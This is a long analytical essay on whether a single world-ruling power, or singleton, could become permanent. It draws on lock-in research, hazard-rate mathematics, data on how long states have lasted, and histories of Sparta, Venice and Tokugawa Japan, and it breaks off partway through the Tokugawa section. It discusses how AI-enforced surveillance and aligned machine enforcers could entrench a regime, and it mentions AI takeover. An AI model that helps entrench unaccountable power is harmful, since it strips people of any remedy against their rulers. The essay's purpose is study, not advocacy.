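# What would make a world-ruling power permanent rather than merely dominant

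## What is a singleton, and when would one count as permanent?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a person, an elected government, a machine or a federation of states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and introduced it to the study of the long-run future. Researchers in that field ask whether choices made in one century could determine the course of civilisation for millions of years, and a world-ruling power seems the most direct way for that to happen. But a power could rule the world without being able to keep control indefinitely, which is the harder task.

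In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the agency at the head of a singleton two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human being) that nobody could threaten or thwart, and even a moral code that had spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, and a machine singleton might enforce only a few background rules and go almost unnoticed. All of these orders could solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every state would like to end but none dares to leave.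 A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

Bostrom does not claim that every singleton would be permanent, although the first power, taken literally, implies it, since an agency that can prevent any threat to its supremacy should never lose it. In his closing paragraph, he writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to stop internal challenges from emerging. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he likewise argues that a world alliance with no external competitors would still have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise. He adds in a footnote that a singleton could put off settling space until it had the control technology to ensure its own long-term stability,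 which implies that a singleton can exist before it has that technology.

Some later summaries define a singleton as an order that prevents threats permanently. Others, like the original definition, don't require permanence. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry last updated in 2020, lists the two powers but no duration, and the definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. If permanence is part of the definition, any argument that a singleton will probably form becomes, without further evidence, an argument that it will probably last.

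### Winning contests and preventing them

Suppose that after a long war, a federation called the Concord commands every army, every launch site and most of the world's computers. In its tenth year a province revolts, and Concord troops retake it within a week. In its thirtieth year a general marches on the capital and loses. The Concord is a dominant power, meaning that it is now stronger than all its opponents together but could still lose its position. If enough generals try, one will probably win, and a single victory would end the Concord's rule. To last millions of years, the Concord would need a very low yearly chance of collapse (the hazard rate).

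Suppose instead that the Concord reads every message, so that it stops the province before anyone there has bought a rifle, and that machines have replaced its generals. The Concord then has no contests left to win, which is much closer to the condition in Bostrom's last paragraph. That condition is about whether challenges arise, not whether they are defeated.

The first Concord may not have been a singleton, since the general got as far as the capital. Even the second Concord will keep its power only as long as its machines work, nobody escapes the planet to build a rival, and it still wants to rule. An agency that can prevent threats at one time may later lose that ability or decline to use it.

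### From lock-in to permanence

A definition of permanence should not require certainty. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; republished by Forethought in 2023) defines an institution as very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability that a hyper-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather and the DNA of future people as random. A less informed person can then give the Concord even odds of being very stable, meaning that they cannot tell whether the observer would give it that very high probability.

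Lock-in, on their account, is an event. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if two things are true:

- Before that moment, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After it, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

Their examples of lock-in include human extinction and the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, after which nobody could ever coordinate them again. The second example makes a singleton impossible, so lock-in can happen without one. A singleton can also exist with very little locked in, as with a young Concord whose council is still arguing about most issues.

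Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. They also count lock-in that ends sooner, for instance when the civilisation meets aliens after a billion years, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is. A world order can likewise count as permanent if it has a high probability of lasting as long as its civilisation, or at least for millions of years.

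In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) had earlier described lock-in in terms of what people are able to do, writing of civilisation getting locked into a bad set of futures, with key aspects of it "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject that wording because it depends on who has which options, which is often hard to say. Suppose the Concord hands its charter to a council of AI systems built to dislike amendments. The council has the votes to amend the charter at any time, but it never will. Whether the charter is "almost impossible to change" then depends on whether a vote the council would never cast counts as one of its options. Defining lock-in in terms of probability avoids this question.

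They concede that the definition cannot distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess about society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument. An order that lasts because nobody can change it meets the definition, and so does one that lasts because the people who could change it never want to, although the difference may matter a great deal to the people living there.

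In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, August 2025), William MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows but still prefers a different central term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot escape, and in some of the main cases that worry him, the people in power could change course but don't. He is also dissatisfied with defining lock-in as any state that persists with high probability. With a loose enough description of the state, that definition includes a pleasant, open society that lasts for thousands of years, while with a tight one it excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its state keeps changing.

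His alternative, persistent path-dependence, covers effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. Lock-in is then a large amount of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins. A footnote to the Forethought essay describes the strict version of lock-in mathematically, as an absorbing state in a Markov process. A Markov process moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Once it enters an absorbing state, it has zero probability of leaving. No government's probability of losing power will be exactly zero, so permanence has to mean something weaker than absorption.

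### The four criteria

Finnveden and colleagues group the reasons why past governments failed to last under foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They further divide rebellion into cases where the state's essential supporters (the people or systems whose active cooperation a ruler needs to stay in power) join the revolt or let it happen, and cases where the rebels can win even against those supporters. Turned round, these failures give four criteria for a permanent world order:

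1. **No outside rivals.** No independent power within reach can defeat the order or outgrow it.
2. **No factions able to overturn it.** No group inside, above all among the essential supporters, can seize the order or split it.
3. **Stable goals.** The order's aims survive a change of ruler and, if the ruler can rewrite its own mind, they survive that as well.
4. **Enforcement without a fatal gap.** Plenty of offences may go unpunished, but none that could end the order, such as building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found a rival in space.

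Technological change has no separate entry because it acts through the other threats, by arming a rival or a faction, shifting values, or opening a gap in enforcement. Natural disasters have no entry either. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the existential risk from nature this century, and they expect an AI civilisation with copies of everything important in many places to be hardier than humanity is now.

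The order has to meet all four criteria at once. Each covers a different way of losing power, so a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. Perfect surveillance of farmers, for example, does not protect against a disloyal secret police. If the Concord had a 90 percent chance of meeting each criterion over the whole period, and the chances were independent, it would meet all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The chances are probably not independent, because one failure can lead to another. Dissidents who escape through a gap in enforcement can become an outside rival a few centuries later, and a quarrel about goals gives a faction something to fight for. To the extent that failures cluster, the joint probability rises above 66 percent, though it can never exceed 90 percent.

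Even so, any one of the criteria can hold while another fails. The Concord could have a loyal army, fixed aims and flawless policing at home, yet eventually face a fleet from an independent colony on Mars whose economy grows faster than the Earth's. By Bostrom's definition, this Concord was never a singleton. Without the colony, the general staff may still split over who is in command. Even if the staff are loyal, inspectors may miss a laboratory that releases something able to wreck the machinery of government everywhere at once.

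Drifting goals differ from other threats to permanence because nobody has to overthrow anything. Suppose the founders' great-grandchildren lawfully and unanimously rewrite the charter, with no rival abroad or plot at home. The world is still a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because one agency remains at the top. But MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of a particular individual or regime, and by that standard the original order has ended. Stable goals matter even to someone who cares only about the institution, since rulers whose aims change may decide to give up power. The Forethought essay allows that a world dictator might do so.

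### AGI, alignment and emulation

MacAskill explains why human rulers have trouble meeting these criteria. They are mortal, they have little control over what their successors will value, and they cannot found an institution that will reliably serve their goals after they die. They also have to work through other people, who have their own desires. Most of the argument that a future order could do better depends on artificial minds.

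Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues assume roughly human-level ability and do not think their argument needs superintelligence. AGI matters for permanence because a ruler could use it to give machines every job on which the order depends, from commanding the army to keeping the power stations running.

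An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its makers or owners intended. It can still make mistakes, but it never deliberately works against those goals. An aligned AI customs inspector might overlook a crate of weapons, but it wouldn't knowingly let the crate through to help rebels. Calling an AI aligned doesn't imply moral approval, since an AI aligned with a tyrant serves the tyrant. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to align advanced AI, but they suspected that enough time and effort would produce a solution good enough for a stable institution.

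Whole-brain emulation would produce a working digital copy of a particular human mind. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a procedure in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software then maps the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection, and a computer runs the whole using models of how the parts behave. People who write a constitution cannot foresee every dilemma, but later officials could ask an emulation of the regime's founder about new ones.

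### Feasible, likely, desirable

A permanent world order is feasible if some group with enough resources could build one by trying. Whether anyone will build one and whether anyone should are separate questions, but people who discuss the subject often confuse the three.

Finnveden and colleagues argue almost entirely about what is feasible. They think that if the great majority of the world's economic and military powers jointly founded an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep to its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long by halting all progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider their estimate of at least 20 percent fairly robust.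 They also point out that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not change later, so showing that one is feasible doesn't show that people will build it.

The available estimates don't give the likelihood of a permanent singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but that estimate doesn't cover how long it would last. In his summary of his Forethought essay *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a chance of over 1 in 3 that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, starts within ten years. Such an explosion could happen without producing a world ruler, or could produce one that doesn't last.

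*AGI and Lock-in* also argues more generally that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should eventually end up in one. The obvious weakness is that the chance might dwindle over time. The paper answers that if stable states ever became permanently very unlikely, some stabilisation would already have happened. That seems right, but it gives little reason to expect a singleton in particular, because extinction is a stable state too.

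Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races and prevent a destructive scramble to colonise space. A bad one would ruin the whole civilisation, which would lack the remedies available today, when neighbours may overtake a misgoverned country, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life can be better. Finnveden and colleagues see some appeal in an institution that is stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that building it might require some of the same procedures as locking in more specific values.

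## How low must the yearly risk of collapse be?

Suppose the Concord has a 0.5 percent chance of falling in any given year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is then 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. People living under it might well think it secure, since most of them would never see it fall.

The yearly risk may change as an order ages. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at age t, and S(t) the probability that the order is still standing at that age. Over a short time dt, the survival probability falls by h(t)S(t)dt, so dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). Since S(0) = 1, the solution is

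S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the total hazard up to age T, which is roughly the sum of the yearly risks. A total of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of survival, a total of 0.69 leaves an even chance, and a total of 5 (the Concord's after a thousand years) leaves 0.7 percent. The timing of the risk doesn't matter, so an order can go through one dangerous century and still have a good chance of reaching age T if the risk in the other centuries is low enough.

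If the hazard is constant, the total is hT, which grows without limit, so any constant hazard, however small, eventually makes collapse certain. An order has a positive probability of lasting forever only if its total hazard over all future time is finite. A falling hazard doesn't guarantee this. If the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, the total still grows without limit, though only logarithmically, whereas if it falls in proportion to 1/t², the total stays finite.

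An order doesn't have to last forever to count as permanent, though, and one with a constant hazard could last millions of years if the hazard were very low. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard must be ln 2 divided by a million, or about 7 in 10 million a year. For a 90 percent chance, it must be about 1 in 10 million a year, almost 50,000 times lower than the Concord's.

### Lock-in escape velocity

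No founder could promise a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million from the first day, but in the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that they wouldn't need to. Suppose the leaders of a world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They could use those years to make it very likely that they rule for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity and thinks it may already be possible.

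*AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process, in which a dominant actor first secures a few decades of stability and later extends it to a few hundred years. Starting this way is easier because the founders don't have to commit all the resources at once, don't need all the technology at the outset, and can put off deciding exactly what to lock in.

Each stage still has some chance of failure. After n stages, 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years have passed, so the Concord gets past a million years at the end of its seventeenth stage. If every stage has a 5 percent chance of failure, the Concord gets that far with probability 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 percent. What happens after that depends on whether the failure chance stays at 5 percent or shrinks:

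| Chance of failure in each stage | Survival after 17 stages (1.3 million years) | After 27 stages (1.3 billion years) | After 37 stages (1.4 trillion years) | In the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% every time | 42% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the stage | 84% | 82% | 81% | 0% |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Only the last of these orders has a finite total hazard. The one in the middle row is certain to collapse eventually, but it would still have an 81 percent chance of lasting over a trillion years. For any period that matters in practice, the size of the early risks is more important than whether the total hazard converges.

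Even the top row requires a very low yearly risk by the seventeenth stage. That stage lasts 655,360 years, and a 5 percent risk spread over that time is about 1 in 13 million a year. The leaders would have to arrange this in advance, and they couldn't tell from their record so far whether they had succeeded. Each stage is about as long as all the earlier ones put together, so a constant hazard that gave the Concord only a 10 percent chance of getting this far would also give it only about a 10 percent chance of getting through the next stage. A fragile order that had been lucky could have the same history as a sturdy one. To be 95 percent confident, the leaders would need to understand why the order is stable.

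Lindy's law is the observation that non-perishable things, such as technologies, tend to have longer futures the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the survival curve that follows if expected future life is always the same multiple of current age. The curve is a power law, with survival proportional to age raised to a negative power. That power must be steeper than −1 for expected life to be finite, so the chance of surviving each doubling of age is below one half. An order that obeyed Lindy's law would therefore have less than 1 chance in 100,000 of getting from its tenth year to its millionth. To reach escape velocity, its yearly risk of collapse would have to fall much faster than the law implies.

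Finnveden and colleagues point out that many of the measures needed for stability take largely the same effort however low the risk must be. Examples include setting up central enforcement of international agreements, or reorganising a government so that it can continuously vet its essential AI systems. Once these are in place, reducing the risk by a few more orders of magnitude might take little extra effort. They concede that other factors could make each further reduction harder, and nobody has run such an institution for long enough to find out.

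### How long states have lasted

Past states provide a starting figure for the yearly risk of collapse and some evidence on whether it falls with age. One way to check is to plot the share of states that survive to each age, as *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) does for species. If the risk is constant, the points form a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. If they form a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, they follow a power law, and older states are less likely to collapse in a given year.

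Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) covers about forty empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, and finds that their yearly risk of collapse did not change with age. An empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, as Kemp summarises the result in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). These empires lasted about 220 years on average, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.45 percent, close to the figure assumed for the Concord.

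*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti 2025) repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. The hazard again looked constant, with an average life of 298 years, or a risk of about 0.34 percent a year. At that rate, about six of the 168 should have lasted a thousand years, and at least five did. Two of them, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty, lasted around 2,000 years, though a constant hazard predicts only about 0.2 empires lasting that long. A few empires may have been much sturdier than the rest, or historians may have been generous in deciding when they began and ended. The dataset treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

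*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in a larger sample, of 324 premodern states. It used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes members of the team as saying that it levelled off "at a high level" and that a second database showed the same pattern. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

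Arbesman and Ciliberti find that youth gives states no protection, while Scheffer and colleagues find that it does. Both find that the hazard doesn't fall as states grow old, which matters more for permanence. An order with either hazard curve would have essentially no chance of lasting a million years. One apparent exception is a study of 22 Chinese dynasties, mentioned by Kemp, that found a power law. I would take it less seriously because the sample is so small.

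Even there, under a power law, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

The figures also depend on what counts as an end. Kemp's dataset, which Scheffer and colleagues drew on, includes full collapses, coups that only replaced the ruling elite, and Rome's change from republic to empire. An institution could survive some of these changes with its aims intact, so the data may overstate the hazard. They can also understate it, because a state may last for centuries while its values change completely, as Rome's did when it became Christian. The longest-lived cases are especially uncertain. Kemp left out 30 polities because their statehood or dates were too doubtful, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

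A more basic problem is that none of these samples contains a state without rivals. Even the largest empires had neighbours, and Ciliberti's explanation for why old empires are no safer than young ones is that they compete for the same resources with others that keep adapting. The sample used by Scheffer and colleagues also stops in 1800. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that the team excluded later states partly because many still exist and partly because modern states work in fundamentally different ways.

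*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* models agrarian states in the Old World, and its results give some idea of what removing the neighbours might do. About 30 percent of the simulated states collapse from within, as their elites outgrow the positions available to them, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few rivals able to invade them, but they don't last correspondingly longer, and all eventually collapse from within.

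Even on the generous assumption that a lack of rivals would cut Ciliberti's yearly risk of 0.34 percent by 70 percent, a risk of about 0.1 percent a year would remain. A world state would then have a little over one chance in three of lasting a thousand years, and practically no chance of lasting a million. The historical record therefore does not support the idea that a human world government would be permanent just because it ruled everyone. The record is much weaker evidence about an order run by machines, which would have to be safer for reasons that applied to no state in these samples.

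### The risk from nature

An asteroid or a volcanic eruption could destroy even a perfectly governed world. Ord puts the existential risk from nature this century at 1 in 10,000, or roughly 1 in a million a year. If he is right and a world order remains as vulnerable as humanity is now, it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving natural risks for a million years. The risk of rebellion would lower that chance further.

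The true risk may be lower. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated limits on the natural extinction risk from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so they treat higher rates as almost ruled out. A less strict standard gives a bound of 1 in 87,000, and counting the two million years of the whole genus *Homo* lowers it to 1 in 870,000. These are upper limits, and much smaller risks would also fit the record of survival.

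Nobody could have observed a history in which humans died out early, so humanity's survival so far may be biased evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it usually changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to evolve, which the team considers implausible.

However, a disaster too small to cause human extinction might still bring down a world government. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite estimates that an eruption on the scale of Toba, the supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, happens once every 60,000 to 6 million years. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone, but at the highest estimated rate, a world order would have to survive about 17 of them in a million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report researcher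 Seth Baum's caution that the bound from the genus *Homo* doesn't account for how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation, such as power grids, which early humans didn't have.

An AI civilisation might be much safer, because it could keep copies of everything important in many places and run on energy sources that don't need sunlight. The second advantage matters because, Finnveden and colleagues argue, natural disasters threaten civilisation worldwide mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years, which would starve people who depend on harvests.

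Escape velocity would require this sort of protection fairly early. In the version where the chance of failure halves at each stage, the eighth stage begins in year 1,270, and the yearly risk from all causes combined can then be only about 1 in 3.3 million. That is less than a third of Ord's estimate of the yearly risk from nature alone.

The Sun sets a later limit. Its brightening will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, and its expansion will eventually end all life here. An order could survive by moving into space, but not if it had halted technological progress too early. Stagnation may therefore help an order last for millions of years but prevent it from lasting trillions. *AGI and Lock-in* lists alien civilisations, the exhaustion of usable energy and possible disruptions of the whole universe as the main remaining limits.

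### What the published probabilities measure

Someone who takes the historical hazard seriously can still give permanence more than a negligible probability if the hazard is uncertain. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the Concord's risk of collapse is 1 percent a year or 1 in 10 million. An order with the average risk, about 0.5 percent a year, would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. But the Concord has about a 45 percent chance of lasting a million years, nearly all of it from the possibility that its risk is 1 in 10 million. The probability of permanence therefore depends mostly on how likely it is that a very safe order can exist and that somebody will build one.

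The best-known estimate covers a much shorter period. Writing on Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A regime with a constant 0.07 percent yearly risk of collapse would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, but only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of lasting a million. Most of Caplan's 5 percent could therefore come from regimes that are far from permanent.

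80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Caplan's conditional estimates, which depend heavily on outside rivals. The probability drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25 percent if that number falls to one.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, makes its own rough estimate for about the next century by multiplying three numbers:

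- a 25 percent chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes indefinite entrenchment technically possible;
- a 25 percent chance that a leader or group then tries to use it;
- a 5 percent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product, about 0.3 percent, is closer than Caplan's figure to a probability of permanence because it concerns entrenchment without an end date, but the regime might dominate only a substantial part of the world. The inputs are also very uncertain. In a comment on what seems to be an earlier version, the researcher David Althaus cites a figure of about 1 in 30,000, roughly ninety times lower. Althaus thinks there may be more than a 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial fraction of the universe indefinitely and cause astronomical suffering. Such a regime could share the universe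 with others, so it wouldn't have to be a singleton. All of these estimates leave out benign permanent orders.

In a broader estimate from August 2025, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance here measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so he is estimating how much about the future will be settled. A lasting balance of power among several countries could settle a great deal without a world ruler.

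The figure of at least 20 percent in *AGI and Lock-in* is the probability that a society stable for a trillion years is possible at all. It can't be compared directly with the 0.3 percent from 80,000 Hours, which also requires somebody to try and to win. Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, but they are less sure that AI systems can be given the intended goals and will keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they don't claim to have found and ruled out every possible source of drift.

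## How did the longest-lived closed regimes last, and why did they fall?

The historical samples mix trading empires with kingdoms that nobody was free to leave. A permanent world order would probably look more like the second kind, a closed regime that restricts exit, entry, outside information and access to office for generations. Sparta, Venice, Tokugawa Japan, Joseon Korea, the Soviet Union and North Korea all restricted at least some of these, and most restricted all four, so their histories give some idea of how closure works and how it fails.

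### Sparta

Sparta's closed system had taken shape by the middle of the sixth century BCE, and the city stayed a leading power in Greece for some 180 years. *The Sparta Game* (Ober and Weingast, 2016) estimates that Sparta had about 9,000 male citizens at its peak. They and their families made up perhaps 35,000 of the 250,000 people there, and lived off the work of about 160,000 helots, slaves whom the citizens owned collectively. The state declared war on the helots every year, and young Spartans killed any who stood out.

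Spartan citizens had little contact with other ways of life. Xenophon, in *Constitution of the Lacedaimonians*, recalls laws that kept foreigners out and banned living abroad, so that outsiders would not demoralise the citizens. Plutarch, in *Instituta Laconica* (1931 translation), gives much the same reason for the ban on foreign travel. Only citizens could hold office.

Ober and Weingast explain the system's stability by arguing that members of an elite have no reason to revolt if each one's share of the spoils is proportional to the trouble he could cause. Spartans fought in a line of heavy infantry, where each man could cause about as much trouble as any other, so their shares had to look equal. But some families owned far more land than others, so the Spartans equalised what citizens consumed in public. Each citizen belonged to a regimental dining club and contributed the same fixed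 amount of food, so a rich man ate no better there than his poorest companion could afford.

A Spartan citizen who couldn't pay his share lost his citizenship, so the citizen body slowly shrank as land passed into fewer hands. Aristotle explains in the *Politics*, reprinted in Ancient History Sourcebook's *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution*, that custom shamed anyone who sold inherited land, but the law let people give it away or bequeath it as they liked. Dowries were large, heiresses were common, and women came to hold nearly two-fifths of the country. The state made matters worse by rewarding men for having several sons, because the sons had to live on one estate and some would become too poor to pay their share.

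Kulesza (2002), in *Spartańska oliganthropia*, assembles the ancient figures for the number of citizens:

| Date | Citizens |
| --- | --- |
| 480 BCE | 8,000 |
| 420s BCE | about 3,500 |
| 390s BCE | 2,500 |
| late 370s BCE | about 1,500 |
| mid-third century BCE | 700 |

Each expulsion made sense to the people who carried it out. They were obeying the law, and one of them would take over the expelled man's land. Ober and Weingast point out that the dining club's food would even get slightly better once its poorest contributor had gone. But each expulsion also left the whole community with one soldier fewer.

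The Spartans knew they were short of citizens. Around 390 BCE a conspirator named Cinadon tried to recruit followers by pointing out how few there were. Devereaux (2019), in his history blog *Collections*, attributes the failure to fix the problem to Sparta's constitution. Sparta's two kings had a say in whom heiresses married, so the richest families gathered round them. The kings' friends were well placed to win seats on the council of elders, 28 men over sixty who served for life. The council helped to set the assembly's agenda and could annul its votes. Any reform meant giving land to poorer men, but those who had lost most from the system could no longer vote, and the people who would have had to propose reform owned the land.

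These checks prevented tyranny because the kings, the elders and the five ephors (magistrates who served for one year) watched one another, but they did not stop a policy that suited both the kings and the elders. Aristotle thought a constitution could last only if every group in the state wanted to keep it. He believed Sparta met this condition, since even poor citizens could become ephors. But Sparta met it partly by reducing the number of people who counted as part of the state.

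In 371 BCE a Theban army defeated the Spartans at Leuctra. The Thebans then invaded Spartan territory and freed Messenia, where many of the helots lived, and Sparta never again became a great power.

Historians disagree about how much the shortage of citizens explains Sparta's fall. Cawkwell (1983), in *The Decline of Sparta*, argues that Sparta "failed for military reasons". In his account, Thebes was politically isolated and the Spartan side had the larger army, but it lost because the Theban general Epaminondas was a genius. That may well account for the battle, but it doesn't explain why a single defeat was enough, when Athens had lost a whole expedition in Sicily in 413 BCE and fought on for another nine years. Aristotle's explanation, a lack of men, seems better here.

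Historians also dispute the cause of the shortage. Doran, in *Demographic Fluctuation and Institutional Response in Sparta*, puts less weight on demotions and more on marriage and reproductive customs that kept the number of citizens from recovering after the great earthquake of the 460s. Ancient writers usually blamed money. *The Influx of Money into Sparta* explains that they dated the decline from the victory over Athens in 404 BCE, which filled the city with gold and silver. The money came too late to explain the loss of citizens, since more than half had gone by the 420s, but the timing fits the change in values better. Xenophon complains that Spartans now boasted of their gold and that their leading men wanted to spend their lives governing foreign cities.

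### Venice

In 1297, a fixed set of Venetian families began to reserve the Great Council, which chose the republic's officials, for themselves and their descendants, but the port was still open to merchants.

Venice's established families had reason to worry about losing their seats on the Great Council. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* traces 8,178 names in the council's surviving lists from 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none by the end, while 50 new families, most of which had grown rich through long-distance trade, had taken 13 percent of the seats. A law of 1297 made re-election nearly automatic for anyone who had sat in the previous four years. In 1319 the council abolished the election of new members, and in 1323 it limited membership to men whose fathers and grandfathers had belonged. The share of families dropping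 out each year fell from about 1.2 percent before the closure to 0.14 percent afterwards.

Some of those excluded resisted violently. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates got into the council chamber, apparently intending to murder members, but someone had overheard the plot, and the authorities hung their bodies in St Mark's Square. An armed rising in 1310 nearly succeeded, and failed partly because a storm cut off communication between its two columns. Puga and Trefler follow historians who see both as reactions to the closure, while other historians attribute them to personal grudges or clan feuds.

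Within a month of the rising, the Great Council set up the Council of Ten, a secretive security body that soon acquired its own police force. The Great Council had also been admitting as members the people most likely to cause trouble. By 1323 it had more than doubled, to about 950 members, and 107 of its 257 families had held no seat on the eve of the closure. In 1355 the Ten quickly crushed an attempt by the doge, the republic's head of state, to overthrow the council. Venice had no comparable internal violence for the next 440 years. Of the regimes considered here, it has the best claim to have solved the problem of factions by human means alone.

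Venice's nobility then shrank for a reason similar to Sparta's. FitzSimons (2013), in *The Political, Economic, and Military Decline of Venice Leading Up to 1797*, follows the historian James Davis in tracing the decline to families that limited marriages and births and put their money into mainland estates. In 1524, one Great Council vote drew 2,095 ballots. By 1797, there were about 1,000 noblemen in a state of nearly three million people, or roughly 0.03 percent. As few as 32 families held real power, and poor nobles gave them their votes in return for salaried posts.

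Unlike Sparta, Venice admitted outsiders to its nobility when it ran short of nobles and money. *Power or exclusive noble rights* (Raines, 1991) describes how, during the seventeenth-century war over Crete, the nobility was depleted and could not pay for the fighting. It refused to sell noble rank officially but admitted 125 families anyway, calling their elevation a reward for services. The new families met the need for a time, but the number of nobles fell again.

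Venice's military weakness had the same cause. The navy had grown out of the merchant fleet, and it decayed as nobles gave up trade for land. By the 1790s, according to an account FitzSimons quotes, the republic had about ten ships of the line and 13,000 badly paid soldiers. Some specialists think general histories exaggerate the decay because they skip over Venice's last century, but nobody thinks Venice could have fought France alone.

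Napoleon was then at war with Austria across northern Italy, and Venice had declared itself neutral. After anti-French violence broke out in Verona and Venetian guns fired on a French ship, he declared war on Venice on 1 May 1797. On 12 May the Great Council voted to dissolve itself, though it lacked the quorum its rules required. In October France handed the city to Austria.

A more vigorous nobility might have got better terms, but it probably couldn't have saved the republic, since French and Austrian negotiators had already agreed in secret in April to divide much of its territory. Poland, a far larger state, had disappeared two years earlier when its neighbors divided it among themselves.

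### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, or military governors, from 1603 to 1868 without ever abolishing their rivals. About 260 lords, the daimyo, kept their own lands, taxes and soldiers. The shoguns barred the "outer lords" from national office. These were lords whose families had not been Tokugawa followers before the decisive battle of Sekigahara in 1600. Some of their domains were large and far from the capital at Edo, now Tokyo. One of them, Chōshū, had lost about two-thirds of its land after the battle, and its samurai continued to resent the loss.

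The shoguns controlled the lords mainly by dictating where they lived. From 1635 each outer lord had to spend every other year in Edo, and the shogunate soon extended the duty to nearly all the other lords. Their wives and heirs stayed there permanently as hostages. Keeping two households and marching a retinue between them also used up money the lords might have spent on weapons.

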